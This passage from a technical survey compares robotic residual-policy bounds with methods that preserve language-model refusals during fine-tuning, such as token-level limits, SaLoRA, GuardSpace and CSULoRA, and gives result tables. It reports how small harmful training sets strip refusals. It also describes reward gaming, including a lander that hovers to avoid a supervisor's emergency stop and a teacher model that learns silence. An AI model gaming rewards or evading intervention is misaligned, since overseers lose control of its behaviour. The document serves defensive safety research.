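where p is the token's current probability, p₀ is its probability under the original model and β sets the strictness of the limit. At the start p equals p₀, so the factor is 1. If a token's probability has tripled, the factor is 0.2 when β is 2 and about 0.95 when β is 0.1. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

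This is the closest counterpart to the robot's action bound, since both restrict the change at every step. But the robot's bound is absolute, while this factor approaches zero without reaching it. The method also applies the limit to the training examples, which may contain no harmful requests, so it protects refusals only indirectly. The model's own weights also change during training, and the frozen copy only supplies p₀.

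The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The task scores measure word overlap with reference answers for summaries and database queries, and correct answers for mathematics.

| Training data | Harmful replies, ordinary training | Harmful replies, token limit | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7% | 50.1% |
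| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7% | 37.4% |

The limit has to vary by token position. With β at 2 for every token, harmful training examples had almost no effect, but training on GSM8k lowered the model's score from 25.5% to 2.1%. With β at 0.1 for every token, training on the harmful examples raised the rate of harmful replies to 86.2%. Robotics has a similar trade-off, where a bound that is too tight stops the residual from fixing mistakes.

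On harmless data, much of the benefit came from the warm-up used with the token limit, a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first ten steps. The warm-up alone cut harmful replies from 23.4% to 3.8% for summaries and from 15.4% to 3.3% for database queries. The token limit alone left the rate for summaries at 23.1%. On harmful examples, the warm-up alone had no effect, the limit alone gave a rate of 29.1%, and the two together gave 4.6%.

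Starting the residual gently therefore matters in both fields. Silver and colleagues kept their robot's residual at zero until the critic had learned enough to guide it. The language model has no critic, but its first updates can be just as destructive.

### Overconfidence and gamed rewards

Those first updates may be so large because the chat model is overconfident. Qi and colleagues observe that, after earlier training, it assigns nearly all probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" when replying to ordinary requests. Replies in task data usually begin with the answer itself, to which the model assigns very low probability, so training greatly changes the probabilities of the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues suspect that this also changes how refusals open. Ten steps of training on database queries raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 13.6%, while more than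 600 steps raised it only to 14.9%.

Overconfidence also produced very large updates in the robot experiments of Rudner and colleagues. Their networks were overconfident in states far from the demonstrations, whereas the chat model is overconfident about a phrase it was trained on many times. A prior whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data would therefore help the robot but probably not the chat model.

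Reward gaming works the same way in robotics and language models, because training in both produces behaviour that scores well without doing the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe a simulated lander whose supervisor presses an emergency stop when the lander descends too quickly near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid the stop learns to stay in the air.

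Their remedy, RIFT, is a form of residual Q-learning. The learner loses 1 point for each intervention and also stays close to a prior policy that has some ability to land. They prove that if some policy avoids every intervention and the prior is given very little weight, this is equivalent to maximising the prior's log-probability, plus an entropy bonus, among the policies that avoid interventions. The intervention penalty rules out crashes, and the prior makes the learner favour landing.

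In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, staying close to the prior did not prevent gaming. Their teacher learned to say nothing, and after a few silences the base model predicted more silence. The lander's prior bases its actions on the craft's current state, so it can keep favouring descent however long the craft has hovered. A language model's base predicts from the whole conversation and tends to continue its pattern. The robotic remedy therefore works for a language model only if the base still favours returning to the task once the gaming has begun.

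### Limits on actions and limits on meaning

Robot actions have a measurable size, so software can cap the final command without any information about the robot's task. Small changes can still accumulate or cause a collision, but similar commands usually have similar immediate effects.

Tokens have no such scale. Suppose a model writing about two cleaning products has just produced "You should", and gives "never" a probability of 55% and "always" 45%. A correction of 0.25 to one logit can make "always" more likely than "never", reversing the advice. A filter can block dangerous answers, but it has to classify them by meaning, whereas a speed limiter only compares two numbers.

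The robot studies measured almost nothing but task success, so their bounds also provide little evidence about what would preserve a refusal or an admission of ignorance. Other behavior may get worse while task success holds. For example, a robot may still assemble a lamp but move more roughly, and a chatbot may still solve equations but be less honest.

### Limiting where an adapter can act

Since the size of a correction is a poor guide for language models, several methods restrict its direction instead. *Safe LoRA* (2024) subtracts a model's weights before alignment from its weights afterwards and uses the difference to define an "alignment subspace". It then projects LoRA updates onto that subspace, keeping the parts that resemble the changes made by alignment. A threshold determines which layers' updates are projected. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tested Safe LoRA with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0.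 *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) similarly compares each layer's update with its projection, but removes the LoRA from the layers that look most harmful.

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, do almost the opposite, keeping the adapter out of directions associated with safety. Their projection works as follows:

1. Run about 300 harmful prompts, with safe replies, through the original model and record the output of each layer to be adapted.
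2. Find the 32 directions that account for most of that output, and make them the columns of a matrix U.
3. Compute C = I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by C removes its components along those 32 directions.
4. Train the adapter with C fixed after it, so that the adapter adds CBAx instead of BAx.

Suppose a layer has two outputs and one protected direction, u = (0.6, 0.8). If the adapter produces (2, 1), its component along u is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2u, or (1.2, 1.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. The layer's output along u therefore stays the same for a given input, whatever the adapter learns.

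The guarantee covers one layer at a time, so the remaining change can still alter the features that later layers compute. The 32 directions may also have little to do with safety in particular, because the method picks the strongest directions in the replies to harmful prompts without comparing them with ordinary text.

SaLoRA nevertheless works well on harmless data. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on Alpaca at rank 16, 23.7% of its replies to harmful prompts were unsafe with LoRA, 15.7% with SafeLoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. SaLoRA also preserved more safety than LoRA without learning less in a test on commonsense questions at the same rank, where it scored 62.9% and gave no unsafe replies, while LoRA scored 59.2% and 7.8% of its replies were unsafe. SaLoRA's higher score depended on a special initialisation of the adapter, without which it did worse than LoRA. The safety test also used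 prompts from the same collection as those used for the projection, although the prompts themselves were different.

This protection largely fails when the training data include harmful examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* mixed 250 harmful examples into a training set of 5,000 (5%). A Llama model then failed to refuse 96% of harmful requests when trained with LoRA and 84% with SaLoRA. For a Qwen model, the figures were 94% and 88%. This is likely because blocking 32 directions leaves thousands of others through which training can teach the model to comply.

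GuardSpace restricts which inputs an adapter responds to, rather than which outputs it can produce. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) collect the inputs X that reach a layer when the model processes harmful prompts. They then build a projection P onto the null space of those inputs, the directions in which the inputs have no component, so that PX = 0. The adapter computes BAPx, which is zero for every sampled input x, whatever the values of A and B.

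If every adapted layer has this property, the whole model processes the sampled prompts as before, so the first token of its reply has the same probabilities. This helps if refusals depend so heavily on the opening. The protection is weaker for new prompts, and also for later tokens if the sample contains only prompts. Sampling more prompts leaves fewer directions in which the adapter can learn. For Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on GSM8K, GuardSpace had an average harmful score of 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for the best earlier method, and an accuracy of 28.0%, compared with 26.0%.

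RefusalGuard comes closest to a residual on a frozen policy. It leaves the original weights fixed and learns small edits to the hidden states, penalising the squared size of each edit's component in a subspace linked to refusal. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.85% of AdvBench requests with RefusalGuard and 70.5% with LoRA. But GSM8K accuracy was 67% with RefusalGuard, compared with 76% with LoRA. The 0.85% figure may be too low, since the same replies had an average harm score of 1.85 and 21% of them apparently received the worst score, 5.

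Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, correct a LoRA after training. Like SafeLoRA, they estimate an alignment subspace from the weights before and after alignment, but they shrink the parts of the update outside it instead of deleting them. They split each update into four blocks, according to whether its inputs and its outputs lie in the subspace. The block inside on both sides stays unchanged, and each of the others is multiplied by 1/(1 + λ), where

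λ = block's energy / (energy of the unchanged block + 5% of total energy)

and energy is the sum of a block's squared entries. If the unchanged block has 10% of the energy and another has 50%, λ is about 3.3 and the larger block shrinks to 23% of its original size.

The table compares the methods on two models trained on 20,000 examples, 1,000 of them unsafe. It shows how often each model failed to refuse AdvBench requests and how well it followed instructions on IFEval.

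| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, failed refusals | Llama-3.2-3B, instructions | Gemma-3-4B, failed refusals | Gemma-3-4B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | 52.3% | 81.2% | 50.2% | 86.8% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

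SafeLoRA succeeded on Gemma and failed on Llama with the same threshold, so a developer could not have relied on one model's result when adapting the other. CSULoRA restored refusals on both, but on Llama it kept only about 60% of LoRA's task gain. The comparison did not include a LoRA update scaled down uniformly to the same instruction score, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing the right directions. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used one random seed and detected refusals by searching for common phrases, which cannot show whether an answer was harmful.

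All these methods depend on finding the directions that matter. But *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that directions that strongly affected safety also strongly affected usefulness, and that harmful and useful prompts activated overlapping regions. A projection may therefore protect refusals partly by blocking useful learning.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) adds that an update can begin at right angles to the sensitive directions and still curve into them as training continues. In its analysis, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply that loss by 16. A projection that stays in place throughout training, such as SaLoRA's, blocks movement into the directions it covers but not into sensitive directions it misses.

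### Gates for language models

Robot researchers also gate corrections, for example by enabling them only where the base policy is uncertain. Language model developers have tried other kinds of gates. Campbell and colleagues' router sends an answer for correction only if it detects a particular kind of harm. GuardSpace also works somewhat like a gate, since its adapters switch off for inputs that resemble the sampled harmful prompts. The signal reported in *Any-Depth Alignment* could let a gate act in the middle of an answer.

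These gates respond to harm rather than uncertainty. The closest thing to an uncertainty gate is the nucleus sampling that Liu, Liu and colleagues used, which stops the aligner from selecting a different token when the base model gives one token almost all the probability.

A gate based on uncertainty could use the base model's logits whenever its top token has a probability of at least 95%, and the corrected logits otherwise. This would protect a refusal that nearly always begins the same way. But a model can be certain to refuse and still split its probability between "I cannot" and "I apologize", in which case the gate would use the corrected logits. To avoid this, the gate would need to group openings by meaning.

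The base model's confidence is also an imperfect guide to which behaviour to protect, as Dodeja and colleagues found with robots. In a language model, the gate would preserve confident falsehoods along with confident refusals. It would also let the correction act when a cleverly worded harmful request leaves the base model unsure whether to refuse, which is where a small shift towards compliance does the most damage.
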